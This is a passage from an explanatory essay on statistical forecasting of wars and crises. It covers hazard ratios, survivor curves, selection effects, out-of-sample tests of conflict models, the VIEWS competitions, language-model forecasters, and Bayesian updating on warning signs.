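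Some condition might double an ordinary hazard of 1% a year for five years and then halve it for good. Such a change is easier to see in a *survivor curve* than in a table of coefficients. The curve plots the share of pairs still at peace after each length of time, which is exp(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated so far.

| Time since the start | Ordinary pairs that have fought | Pairs with the condition that have fought |
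|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 30 years | 25.9% | 20.1% |

The two curves cross at fifteen years. A researcher who estimated a single hazard ratio from fifteen years of data would get roughly 1 and might report that the condition has no effect, although it affects the hazard in every one of those years. The curves also show the absolute risk, which a hazard ratio does not.

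A survivor curve can be misleading if it holds fixed a covariate that changes over time. A ten-year curve for "pairs in crisis" describes a crisis that lasts ten years, which hardly ever happens. A forecaster should instead draw the curve for a realistic path, such as six weeks of crisis followed by calm.

### Conflicts that get harder to end

*Duration dependence* means that a hazard depends on how long something has already lasted. The best recent estimates are for the hazard that a war ends. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how long 264 civil conflicts between 1946 and 2008 lasted. In the first four years, the hazard of ending was 0.57 a year, or a 43% chance of ending each year. From the fifth year on, it was 0.09, or about 9% a year. A civil war that has reached its fifth year would therefore last about eleven more years on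 average.

They also fitted a *Weibull* model, in which the hazard follows a smooth curve that can only steadily rise or steadily fall. The result was similar, with the hazard of ending in the tenth year less than a quarter of that in the first.

These figures probably understate how hard long wars are to end, because the calculation left out 35 conflicts that were still going on when the data ended. Long wars are the most likely to be unfinished on any given date, so excluding these censored cases removes long wars disproportionately.

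The chance that a war ends can fall as the war goes on even if fighting doesn't itself make peace harder. Some wars may be easy to end and others hard from the start, and after a few years mostly the hard ones are left. The same sorting happens among pairs of countries at peace. Suppose nine in ten pairs have a 0.5% chance of a dispute every year, one in ten has a 10% chance, and neither figure ever changes. The average chance in the first year is 1.45%. Among pairs that get through twenty years without a dispute, it is only 0.64%, because most of the dangerous pairs have dropped out. A long peace can therefore appear to have made the pairs safer when it hasn't.

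By contrast, Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, fitted a Weibull model to 63 enduring rivalries between states and found that the hazard of a rivalry ending rises as it goes on. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because researchers call a rivalry enduring only after it has lasted a long time, which excludes short-lived hostilities. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that long confrontations are always the hardest to end.

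Duration dependence could also matter for crises, because the estimate of about 14 more steps for a typical crisis assumes that every step has the same chance of being the last. If crises behave like civil wars, which nobody has shown, a crisis that has already lasted months will continue for longer than that assumption implies, and the risk of war will keep accumulating.

A war's risk of getting much worse also accumulates the longer it lasts. Clauset and colleagues found that each additional year of fighting carried about a 10% chance that annual deaths would double and a 1% chance that they would grow tenfold or more. At those rates, a civil war in its fifth year, with a 0.09 hazard of ending each year, has about a one in ten chance of a tenfold jump in annual deaths before it ends. The true figure is probably lower for the deadliest civil wars, which tend to de-escalate. Wars between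 states showed no such tendency, but the evidence for them is limited to 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars.

### Do past crises make war more likely?

Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?*, used these methods to study how the hazard of war between two states varies with the number of crises they have already had. Their data covered pairs of states from 1918 to 1995, with 448,063 observations but only 27 wars. Compared with pairs that had no earlier crisis, the hazard of war was 4.3 times as high after one crisis, 17.2 times after two, and 20.0 times after three or more.

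The ratios are large, but they multiply small hazards. Twenty-seven wars in 448,063 observations is about one war per 16,600 observations, and twenty times that rate is still only 0.12%, or one in 830. For a pair that is otherwise average, 0.12% a year is probably too high, because the overall average already includes the dangerous pairs.

The ratios are also very uncertain. If, for illustration, 12 of the wars involved pairs with no earlier crisis and four involved pairs with exactly two, a standard approximation would put the 95% range for the ratio of 17.2 at roughly 5.5 to 53. The data are enough to show that pairs with several past crises face a higher risk of war than pairs with none, but not whether a third crisis raises the risk further, because the gap between 17.2 and 20.0 is tiny compared with errors of this size.

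The comparison group creates a less obvious problem. Nearly half a million observations must include many pairs of countries like Suriname and Malaysia, which have nothing to fight about and no easy way to reach each other. These pairs add peaceful years to the no-crisis group, which lowers its hazard. If half of that group's years came from pairs that could never fight, removing them would double the group's hazard and, before any adjustment for other traits, halve all three ratios. A forecaster who multiplies the base rate for a handful of serious rivals by 20 is therefore using a ratio that researchers measured against a very different baseline.

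The ratios compare pairs by their crisis histories. A pair with three past crises has the ratio of 20 on a quiet day as well as during a confrontation, so the ratios don't measure how much the hazard rises when a new crisis starts. Anyone who begins with a base rate for habitual rivals and then multiplies it by 20 because those rivals have had many crises is counting the same history twice.

Pairs of major powers had more crises than other pairs but no clearly higher hazard of war. If the hazard is the same, each of their crises must be less likely to end in war than a crisis between other pairs. That would fit the idea that great powers manage their confrontations more carefully because a war between them would be so destructive. But very few of the 27 wars can have been between major powers, so the data may also be too sparse to detect a substantially higher hazard.

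### The hot-hand objection

*Hot Hand*, Gartzke and Simon's 1999 critique of rivalry research, had already challenged the idea that one conflict makes the next more likely. The title refers to basketball fans' belief that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score with the next shot. But a run of baskets may only show that the player is good or lucky, and a run of crises may only show that two states were prone to war all along.

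The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the yearly data from Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn. The table compares the actual rate of disputes, by the number a pair had already had, with the rate in the imaginary population described above, in which 10% of pairs are dangerous and no dispute changes the risk of another. Both sets of pairs are followed for 36 years.

| Earlier disputes | Observed pair-years | New disputes | Actual rate per year | Rate if disputes change nothing |
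|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,158 | 205 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| One | 2,084 | 98 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Two | 725 | 57 | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Three | 342 | 28 | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| Four or more | 134 | 17 | 12.7% | 10.0% |

The imaginary rates climb about as steeply as the real ones. Each new dispute filters out more of the harmless pairs, until almost all the remaining pairs are dangerous and the rate levels off at 10%. Colaresi and Thompson's ratios also level off after the second crisis, as filtering would produce, but their errors are so wide that the pattern is weak evidence for any explanation.

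They answer the objection by pointing out that the model already accounts for other traits of a pair, including major-power status, and a history of crises still goes with a higher hazard. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a known trait such as major-power status explains the whole pattern. In the data on disputes, such controls explain much of the rise in the rate after a first dispute, but not all of it. The raw rate is about four times as high after one dispute as before it. After adjusting for democracy, economic growth, alliances, borders, relative strength, trade and the time since the last dispute, Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn estimated that each earlier dispute raises the hazard by 36%.

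What remains could still come from traits nobody has measured, such as an old grievance over a holy site or a national myth about a lost province. Researchers have two main tools for handling such traits. A *frailty model* gives each pair a hidden multiplier on its hazard, drawn from an assumed distribution, and estimates how widely the multipliers vary. A *cure model* lets some pairs, such as Suriname and Malaysia, be immune, whereas the ordinary Cox model implies that every pair eventually fights. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues recommend both for research on conflict. But a frailty model's results can depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and the method generally requires the multiplier to be unrelated to the measured covariates. A pair's number of past crises would violate that requirement, because the multiplier would help determine it. With only 27 wars among thousands of pairs,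 very few pairs can have fought more than once, so the data contain little information about any pair's propensity to fight.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. A crisis may harden each side's image of the other and set off an arms race, which would make the next crisis more dangerous. Or it may reveal who is stronger and more determined, which would remove a reason to fight. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues point out that the baseline hazard would rise from one conflict to the next in the first case and fall in the second. If each process is at work in some rivalries, the average hazard across all of them could rise, fall or barely change.

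Past crises help predict war whichever side is right, but the disagreement matters when a new dispute occurs. In the imaginary population, a pair picked at random has a 1.45% chance of a dispute in the first year. If it has one, the probability that it belongs to the dangerous group rises from 10% to 69%, and a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of another dispute the following year to about 7%, even though the first dispute itself changed nothing. Any forecaster already places India and Pakistan in the dangerous group, so one more dispute would barely change the estimate if Gartzke and Simon are right. If past crises do cause later wars, another dispute would raise the hazard again.

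## How well do conflict models predict cases they were not fitted to?

A hazard ratio can be large and clearly not due to chance, yet nearly useless for predicting the next war. Suppose researchers followed pairs of states for 100,000 pair-years, 1,000 of which contained a crisis. If the chance of war was 2% in a crisis year and 0.1% in a calm one, the hazard ratio would be about 20, and they would see about 20 wars in crisis years and 99 in calm years. If crises made no difference, only about one of those wars would be expected in a crisis year, so the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

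Now a forecaster uses this finding to predict war in every crisis year and peace in every calm year.

| Forecast | War follows | No war follows |
|---|---|---|
| War | 20 | 980 |
| Peace | 99 | 98,901 |

The 980 mistaken warnings are *false positives*, and the 99 wars without a warning are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of warnings that prove right, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of wars that the forecaster warned about, here 20 out of 119, or 17%. The forecaster is right 98.9% of the time, but someone who predicted peace every time would be right 99.9% of the time.

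Most conflict models produce a probability, so forecasters must choose a threshold above which to issue a warning. A lower threshold catches more wars and produces more false alarms.

In *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010), Ward, Greenhill and Bakke examined two of the most influential models of civil war and found that a variable's statistical significance was a misleading guide to how well it predicted. An out-of-sample test, in which researchers fit a model to some cases and score it on others, is a better check. Beck, King and Zeng call this the gold standard in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (2000), because a powerful model can match accidental quirks of the cases it was fitted to.

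Even an out-of-sample score can make a model look better than it is. *Triangulating War* (2018) fits two models of fatal disputes between states to data from 1816 to 1990 and uses them to forecast 1991 to 2001. Only one of the models includes measures of the network of relations among states. The usual score comes from a *ROC curve*, which plots the share of real conflicts caught against the share of peaceful cases wrongly flagged. The network model did better on all 11 test networks by that score, but on only six by a score that uses precision, the share of flagged cases that are real conflicts. A thousand false alarms among a million peaceful cases barely change a ROC curve, but they matter a great deal to an official who has to respond to each one.

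### Ruling war out and ruling it in

*Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gathers the prediction records of several leading models. The main example for conflict between states is *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future* (Gleditsch and Ward, 2013). Gleditsch and Ward argued that most models ignore what states fight about, so they added contentious issues, such as rival claims to territory, and attempts to manage them. This improved out-of-sample forecasts, but only 44 of the 125 cases the model rated as high-risk became disputes, a precision of 35%. These were militarized disputes, which include mere threats, so precision for war would be far lower.

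In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) built a model of civil war from data on daily events, such as what governments and their opponents demand, concede and do to each other. They published in advance a list of the 30 countries most at risk in the first half of 2016. Thirteen of the 30 (43%) had a civil war in that period, compared with 2 of the 134 countries the model rated as safer.

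The model therefore looks much better at ruling war out than at ruling it in, but much of that difference arises because civil war is rare. Only 15 of the 164 countries had one, or 9%, so a forecaster who called every country safe would have been right 91% of the time. Being on the list raised the odds of civil war about 7.6-fold, and being absent from it cut them about 6.6-fold. Although the evidence is about equally strong in both directions, absence from the list made peace nearly certain, while being on it meant only a roughly even chance of war. A warning of the same strength would raise a 1% chance of war to only about 7%.

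The figure of 13 out of 30 also overstates the forecasts' foresight. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found that Blair and Sambanis had scored these forecasts on whether a country had a civil war, instead of whether a new one began. A war already under way, which is easy to forecast, could thus count as a successful prediction. Precision for new wars must have been lower unless all 13 were new.

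Beger and colleagues also reanalysed the paper's main claim, that a model based on escalation theories outperforms less theory-based alternatives. After they corrected what they considered mistakes, several of the alternatives did better. Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called that conclusion false and argued that it depends on a minor technical choice, whether to smooth the ROC curves. The ranking probably isn't secure with or without smoothing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) plots wide margins of uncertainty around Blair and Sambanis's smoothed curves.

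Other models have missed a large share of the conflicts they were meant to predict, so a low forecast isn't always reassuring. One well-known model of political instability predicted only six of the 17 cases that occurred between 2005 and 2014. In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published forecasts of conflict for every country up to 2050. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) checked these against events up to 2018. According to Chen and colleagues, the forecasts predicted more than half of new conflicts but did much worse on small ones. PRIO acknowledges in *Can We Predict Civil War?* that the forecasts were wrong about Libya and Syria in 2011.

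Chen and colleagues also built their own model to predict the start of international crises between 1995 and 2017. It flagged 87 of more than a million pair-months. Crises began in 42 of those, and it missed none. A precision of 48% is high when crises began in only about one pair-month in 26,000, but the model was tested on the same data used to fit it. They report that it did worse out of sample.

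The test was also affected by *leakage*, which means that information a forecaster could not have had gets into the forecast. One of the model's strongest predictors was each state's number of crisis links over the *whole* period, so its prediction for 1996 drew on crises as late as 2017. The 48% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

### Why so many warnings are false

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the false alarms, including *strategic indeterminacy*. A government that expects its opponent to counter a predictable move has a reason to do something else. A statistical model will probably also fail to predict a move that the opponent didn't expect. The incentive to be unpredictable grows with the stakes, which makes great-power crises harder to forecast.

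On this account alone, states' visible behaviour should reveal little about when a crisis will start. Chen and colleagues' second model, which separates whether a pair of states is at risk from when its crisis begins, largely fits that expectation. Most measures of what states had recently said and done were weak guides to timing, although physical hostility was an exception. Among pairs that included a fairly undemocratic state, however, all of those measures were informative about timing. The researchers suggest that leaders of such states face worse consequences at home for backing down, so their threats commit them more. This result again describes the data the model was fitted to, so it is more a promising hypothesis than a tested forecasting rule.

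Strategic behaviour also distorts what researchers learn from the moves they can see. Suppose a defender sends troops to a border to deter an attack. Weakly motivated challengers stay away, and only the most determined go ahead. A researcher who studies the resulting crises will find that sending troops is associated with more fighting, even if it prevented most attacks. This is a *selection effect*, because the cases in which the policy worked never enter the data.

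Another explanation extends Gartzke's bargaining argument from wars to crises, which are also costly enough that governments want to avoid them. Chen and colleagues compare this bargaining to the stock market, where investors can't easily profit from public news because prices already reflect it. Growth in a state's army should therefore change the terms of a deal more than the chance of a deal failing.

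The evidence mostly fits. Measures of relative power did poorly in Chen and colleagues' models, apart from two related to national income. But governments don't always bargain efficiently. Chen and colleagues expected domestic politics to cause the exceptions, because a leader may gain from a confrontation even if it harms the country. Their measures of how secure and capable each government was helped explain when crises began.

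Some false alarms may be cases where intervention prevented a war. If mediators and allies intervene where war looks most likely, some of the 81 high-risk cases in Gleditsch and Ward's test that stayed quiet may have done so because of the intervention. Models would then underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are when nobody intervenes. This explanation is harder to test, since nobody can observe the same case without the intervention. It should matter less if modelers can predict who will intervene, and *Forecasting conflict management in militarized interstate disputes* (2015) reports that a model can do so accurately. Gleditsch and Ward already included some conflict management in their model, and two thirds of its warnings were still false, so intervention is unlikely to explain most of them.

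The most obvious explanation is that there are few cases. The ICB dataset held only 487 international crises when Chen and colleagues wrote, and causes can combine in almost endless ways, so few new confrontations closely resemble an old one. Old cases may also be poor guides. Jenke and Gelpi's *Theme and Variations* (2017) used out-of-sample tests to check whether the causes of interstate conflict stay the same over time. It found that different variables best explained war before 1914, between the world wars, and after 1945.

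More data would help, but perhaps not enough. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) used two decades of detailed records of local violence in Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors for each year, which is data most conflict researchers lack. Its models reliably identified places that stayed violent but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. Local violence in two countries is very different from a standoff between states, but the result suggests that scarce data is not the only obstacle.

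Some of the missing information is secret. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which involved two nuclear powers. The ICB data date its start to June 7, 1995, when Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. Lee's office had told the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, about the trip through a secret channel and had received no warning of consequences. Beijing at first only protested publicly. It decided to escalate later in June, after military leaders who thought Jiang was too soft on Taiwan pressed for a harder line. No standard dataset would have recorded that pressure at the time. A well-placed intelligence agency might have detected it, so forecasters with access to secret information might do better than those who rely on public data.

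### Forecasts of battle deaths

The most developed public forecasting system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which PRIO and Uppsala University run. It produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. For 2026, PRIO reported that the system projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had serious violence.

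The VIEWS team has organised two competitions. In the first, researchers predicted how much the number of deaths would change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models did worse than a benchmark that always predicted no change. The best individual models were complex ones built from large datasets, but even they tended to miss conflicts in places that had been peaceful.

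A forecast of no change is hard to beat because most places are at peace most of the time. In a typical month, 87% of countries have no deaths from the violence VIEWS tracks. A forecast of the most likely outcome will therefore nearly always be zero, which doesn't help someone worried about an unlikely catastrophe. A forecast of the average is hardly better, because very different risks can have the same average. A 1% chance of 120 deaths has an average of 1.2, and so does an 80% chance of one death with a 20% chance of two.

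The second competition therefore asked teams to give a probability for each possible death toll. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began, so they could not have used data from it. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data from before that year, so that the organisers could compare the forecasts with simple benchmarks. The table gives the average error of four benchmarks for country forecasts. The error of the "always zero" forecast equals the average number of deaths per country per month.

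| Year | Always zero | Same as last known month | Range over the past 12 months | Range for all countries over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Average, 2018–2023 | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

Of the four methods, using a country's own past 12 months was best on average and in every year except 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That year it did worse than always predicting zero. The best method in 2022, by a tiny margin, gave every country the same forecast, drawn from the whole world's record. This makes sense, because when a war is about to break out in a new place, a forecast based on that place's recent history will be too low.

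The very large error for 2023 came from the opposite mistake, extending the worst month of a war into the next year. The last month of data was October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its height, and a peace agreement followed in November. A forecaster who makes this mistake can have a larger error than one who ignores the war altogether.

### Language models

Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, trained language models on news reports to predict whether violence between two armed groups would rise, fall or level off. Standard conflict datasets keep only a few facts from each report, such as the date, the place and the number of deaths, and people take at least several weeks to code them by hand. The language models beat models that used only conflict history. But the researchers tested them on the 25 pairs of groups that news agencies had covered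 most in late 2021, and pairs like these are generally already fighting. The result is encouraging for predicting escalation within wars, but it leaves open whether the method can predict new ones.

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave general-purpose language models 60 days of evidence about Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan or Ukraine. The models had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Deaths rose that much in 65 of 310 test cases, or 21%.

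Nemkova and Indukuri scored the forecasts with *F1*, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A model that answered once, without reviewing its answer, scored 0.278. The best version first identified why it was uncertain, for example because its sources conflicted, and then took a step suited to that problem, such as comparing the sources one by one. It scored 0.379, with the largest gains in Ukraine and Myanmar.

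The improvement is less impressive because predicting escalation in all 310 cases would score 0.347. The published scores imply that the best version issued about 167 warnings, of which 44 were right, a precision of 26%. The basic version's precision was about 22%, hardly better than picking cases at random. After rescaling, every version's probabilities had a *Brier score* (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.165 or 0.166, and forecasting 21% every time would also score 0.166.

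These results come from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Today's models are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence about what the best current systems could do. Any new system should still have to beat a forecaster who always repeats the base rate, and the same standard applies to forecasts about AI.

### From civil wars to great powers

Almost all of these tests concern civil wars, deaths in wars already under way, or minor disputes between states. Their most dependable finding, that violence persists where it already exists, is of little use for forecasting war between great powers at peace. The United States and China have no recent battle deaths from fighting each other, so a model that relies on recent deaths will predict none. That prediction will be correct while peace lasts, but the model will fail to predict the start of a war.

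The explanations for false alarms do not all apply equally well to great-power crises. Governments in these crises have even stronger reasons to avoid war and to hide their plans, so false alarms should be at least as common. But few outsiders have much influence over Washington, Beijing or Moscow, so if mediation has made warning signs look less dangerous in the general data, the same signs could be more dangerous between great powers. If the finding about undemocratic governments holds up, Chinese and Russian threats would be somewhat more informative than American ones, although the finding comes mostly from much weaker states.

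Predicting a crisis is also different from predicting a war, since only between 8% and 21% of crises outside long wars have reached full-scale war. Suppose, generously, that 48% of a model's crisis warnings were correct, the precision that Chen and colleagues' model achieved on its own data. Each warning would then imply about a 4% to 10% chance of war. That is far above the annual base rate for almost any pair of states, but nine or more out of ten such warnings would still pass without a war.

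## When should a crisis change an annual base rate?

An annual base rate already includes crises. If a pair of rivals has averaged one war per century, that average covers both the quiet decades and the weeks of crisis, when the war most likely began. Forecasters should therefore use a higher rate than the average during a crisis and a lower one in calm periods. The size of the adjustment depends on the long-run rate, the share of time the pair spends in crisis, and the ratio of the hazard in crisis to the hazard in calm.

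### Splitting the average

Suppose a pair of states is at peace for T years and spends a fraction f of that time in crisis. The expected number of wars is the hazard in each condition multiplied by the time spent in it, or (1 − f)T × λ_calm + fT × λ_crisis. Dividing by T gives the long-run rate:

λ_average = (1 − f) × λ_calm + f × λ_crisis

The crisis hazard is the calm hazard multiplied by the hazard ratio r. Substituting r × λ_calm and rearranging gives

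λ_calm = λ_average / (1 − f + f × r)

For illustration, suppose a pair of states has an average war hazard of 1% a year, spends 5% of its time in crisis, and has a hazard 50 times as high in crisis as in calm. Its calm hazard is then 1% / (0.95 + 0.05 × 50), or about 0.29% a year, and its crisis hazard is about 14.5% a year. A one-month crisis therefore carries about a 1.2% chance of war, slightly more than the 1% for an average year.

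The ratio of 50 compares crisis with calm, so it applies to the calm hazard, which is lower than the 1% average. Multiplying 1% by 50 gives a hazard of 50% a year and a 4.1% chance of war in the month, which is about three and a half times too high. Using 50% in crises and 1% the rest of the time would forecast 3.45 wars a century for a pair that averages one.

The shortcut's error is much smaller with a ratio of 5 instead of 50. Multiplying 1% by 5 gives 5% a year, while the correct crisis hazard is 4.2%. The table shows this case and two others with different shares of time in crisis, all with the same 1% average.

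| Share of time in crisis | Hazard ratio | Calm hazard per year | Crisis hazard per year | Chance of war in a one-month crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.29% | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.83% | 4.2% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.67% | 33.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 50 | 0.09% | 4.6% | 0.39% |

The rarer crises are, the more a crisis should move the forecast. A forecaster who counts every tense month as a crisis, and so has a pair of countries in crisis a fifth of the time, can't justify a crisis forecast much above four or five times the average. Even that would be too high in practice, because a loose definition also includes harmless months, which lower the average risk during crises.

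The crisis hazard also can't exceed the average hazard divided by f, the share of time a pair spends in crisis, because at that limit all of the pair's wars begin in crises. For a pair in crisis 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times the average. A hazard ratio of 50 already gives 14.5 times the average, and a ratio of 500 gives only 19.3 times. So once most wars begin in crises, even a tenfold error in the hazard ratio matters much less than an error in how often crises happen.

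Cancer researchers make the same correction. A doctor can't estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer by multiplying the national rate by her relative risk, because the national rate already includes other women with the same risk factors. *Breast cancer risk prediction and individualised screening based on common genetic variation* describes the standard method. The first step is to multiply the national rate by one minus the *population attributable risk*, which is the share of cases that the risk factors account for. In the war example that share is 71%, so the calm hazard is again 1% × 0.29, or 0.29%.

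The software *iCARE* (Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues, 2020) estimates a person's absolute risk of disease by combining relative risks from one study with disease rates from another. It also requires a sample of people whose risk factors are representative of the population behind the disease rates. Conflict forecasters violate this requirement when they apply a hazard ratio estimated from all pairs of states to a base rate counted from a few bitter rivals.

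### Why calm forecasts have to come down

Forecasters can easily forget to lower their estimates in calm periods, since hardly anyone asks for a forecast of war in a quiet month. In the illustrative case, war has a 1% annual rate, or 0.083% in an average month, and 5% of months are crisis months. A forecaster who uses 1.2% in crisis months but keeps 0.083% in calm ones will average 0.139% a month, or about 1.7% a year. To bring the average back to 0.083%, the calm-month forecast has to drop to 0.024% (0.95 × 0.024% + 0.05 × 1.2% ≈ 0.083%).

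The same constraint applies to one person looking ahead. Suppose they plan to forecast 1.2% if next June is a crisis month and 0.024% if it is calm, and they think a crisis in June is 5% likely. Their forecast today for June must be 0.083%. If it were lower, they would expect to raise it later, so they should raise it now. Statisticians call a series a *martingale* if its expected next value equals its present value.

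We can check whether forecasters update correctly without knowing the right answer. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure belief movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. If a person updates correctly, their total movement equals, on average, the uncertainty removed.

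For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%. The squared changes add up to a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

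Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters moved their estimates 20% more than what they learned justified. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit rather than bad luck with particular questions. Prices in a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should. People who react to every alarming headline would err in the same direction as the geopolitical forecasters, though geopolitics may simply be harder to forecast than sport.

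If a forecast with a fixed deadline, such as war before the end of the year, starts at 1%, a consistent forecaster can raise it to 15% at most one time in fifteen. Otherwise, their later forecasts would average more than 1%. Someone who starts at 1% and reaches 15% in half of crisis years is overreacting or starting too low.

### A crisis as evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by a different method. The odds of war after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. That ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if war is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if war is not coming.

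In the illustrative case, crises produce 2.5 of every 3.45 wars, so about 72% of wars begin during one. Crises are under way in about 5% of the months in which no war begins, so the likelihood ratio is about 14.6. The odds of war in an average month are about 1 to 1,200. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1 to 82 in a crisis month, or a probability of 1.2%. Multiplying by the hazard ratio of 50 instead would repeat the earlier mistake, because the average already includes crisis months.

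Some alarming signs should barely move a forecast because they are also common in peacetime. Suppose harsh speeches precede 90% of wars but also occur in 60% of peaceful months. Their likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a monthly chance of war from 0.083% to 0.125%. Now suppose embassy evacuations precede only 20% of wars but occur in 0.5% of peaceful months. Their ratio is 40, which raises the same chance to about 3.2%. These figures are invented, but in general a sign's value depends on how much more often it appears before wars than in peaceful months.

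In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster prone to both errors would raise the probability of catastrophe too much after each speech and too little after countries evacuated their embassies.

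In the 1960s, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried using likelihood ratios to warn of war. Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, describes the work in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts judged only how likely each new report would be if war were imminent and if it were not, and a computer did the multiplication. If troops moving to a border seemed twice as likely when war was imminent as when it was not, the ratio was 2.

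Zlotnick found that such reports lose their value as a crisis develops. Suppose a big power has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour. By then, the likely alternative to invasion is heavy pressure short of invasion rather than ordinary peace, and a government applying that pressure would also move troops to the border. The likelihood ratio for the troop movement is therefore close to 1, though in hindsight the movement looks like obvious proof.

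Other evidence affects the outcome instead of reflecting it. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that America would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The warning was meant to deter Moscow, but a mechanical analyst would raise the odds of missiles because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were on their way. In such cases, Zlotnick advises dropping the usual procedure and asking directly how the warning would change an even chance. The same problem arises whenever one side in a crisis sends a carrier group to deter the other.

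### An experiment during a real crisis

In August 1969, several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the CIA used the warning to compare ordinary judgment with likelihood ratios. On August 30, six senior analysts, each from a different office, put the chance of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

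Each week after that, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet Union not calling up its reserves, and estimated how likely each event would have been with and without a coming attack. Applying Bayes' theorem to those answers gave a second estimate. There was no attack, and for five of the six analysts the second estimate had been lower than the intuitive one throughout.

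This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one crisis with one outcome, and any method that lowered every estimate would have done equally well. For the sixth analyst, who began at 85%, the calculated estimate was always higher than the intuitive one. Fisk valued the method more as a way to keep track of the analysts' judgments. It showed, for example, that one analyst thought a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had no bearing on the chance of war, while another took it as a strong sign of peace.

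The more serious weakness is that both methods started from the same intuitive numbers of August 30 rather than from a base rate, and a few weeks of careful updating can't correct a bad starting point. For a pair of countries with the illustrative average of 1% a year, reaching even 20% for a single month would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 300. The Soviet Union and China had already fought on their border that spring, so their rate was surely higher than 1%, and the analysts had secret reports. Still, anyone who says 20% should be able to cite evidence of roughly that strength.

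According to *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, the agency kept using the approach in the 1970s, when one of its offices applied it to the chance of a North Vietnamese offensive and to renewed fears of fighting between the Soviet Union and China.

### Counting the same warning twice

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if each sign carries its own information. An ambassador's recall, a deadline and a mobilization may all follow from a single government decision, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. The CIA experimenters tried to prevent this by merging overlapping items into a master list. When one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed the same event as a contact between Soviet and American officials, they counted it once.

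Earthquake researchers have measured how much overlap between warning signs can matter. They often describe a sign by its *probability gain*, the share of earthquakes that strike under an alarm divided by the share of time or area the alarm covers. A forecaster can multiply an average rate by this gain, which is 72% / 5%, or about 14.5, in the war example. *Earthquake Forecasting Based on b Value and Background Seismicity Rate* reports that, in China's Yunnan province, a low ratio of small earthquakes to large ones had a gain of 2.64 and a high rate of background activity had a gain of 1.91. Together, the two signs had a gain of 3.69. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 5.04, which overstates the joint evidence by more than a third.

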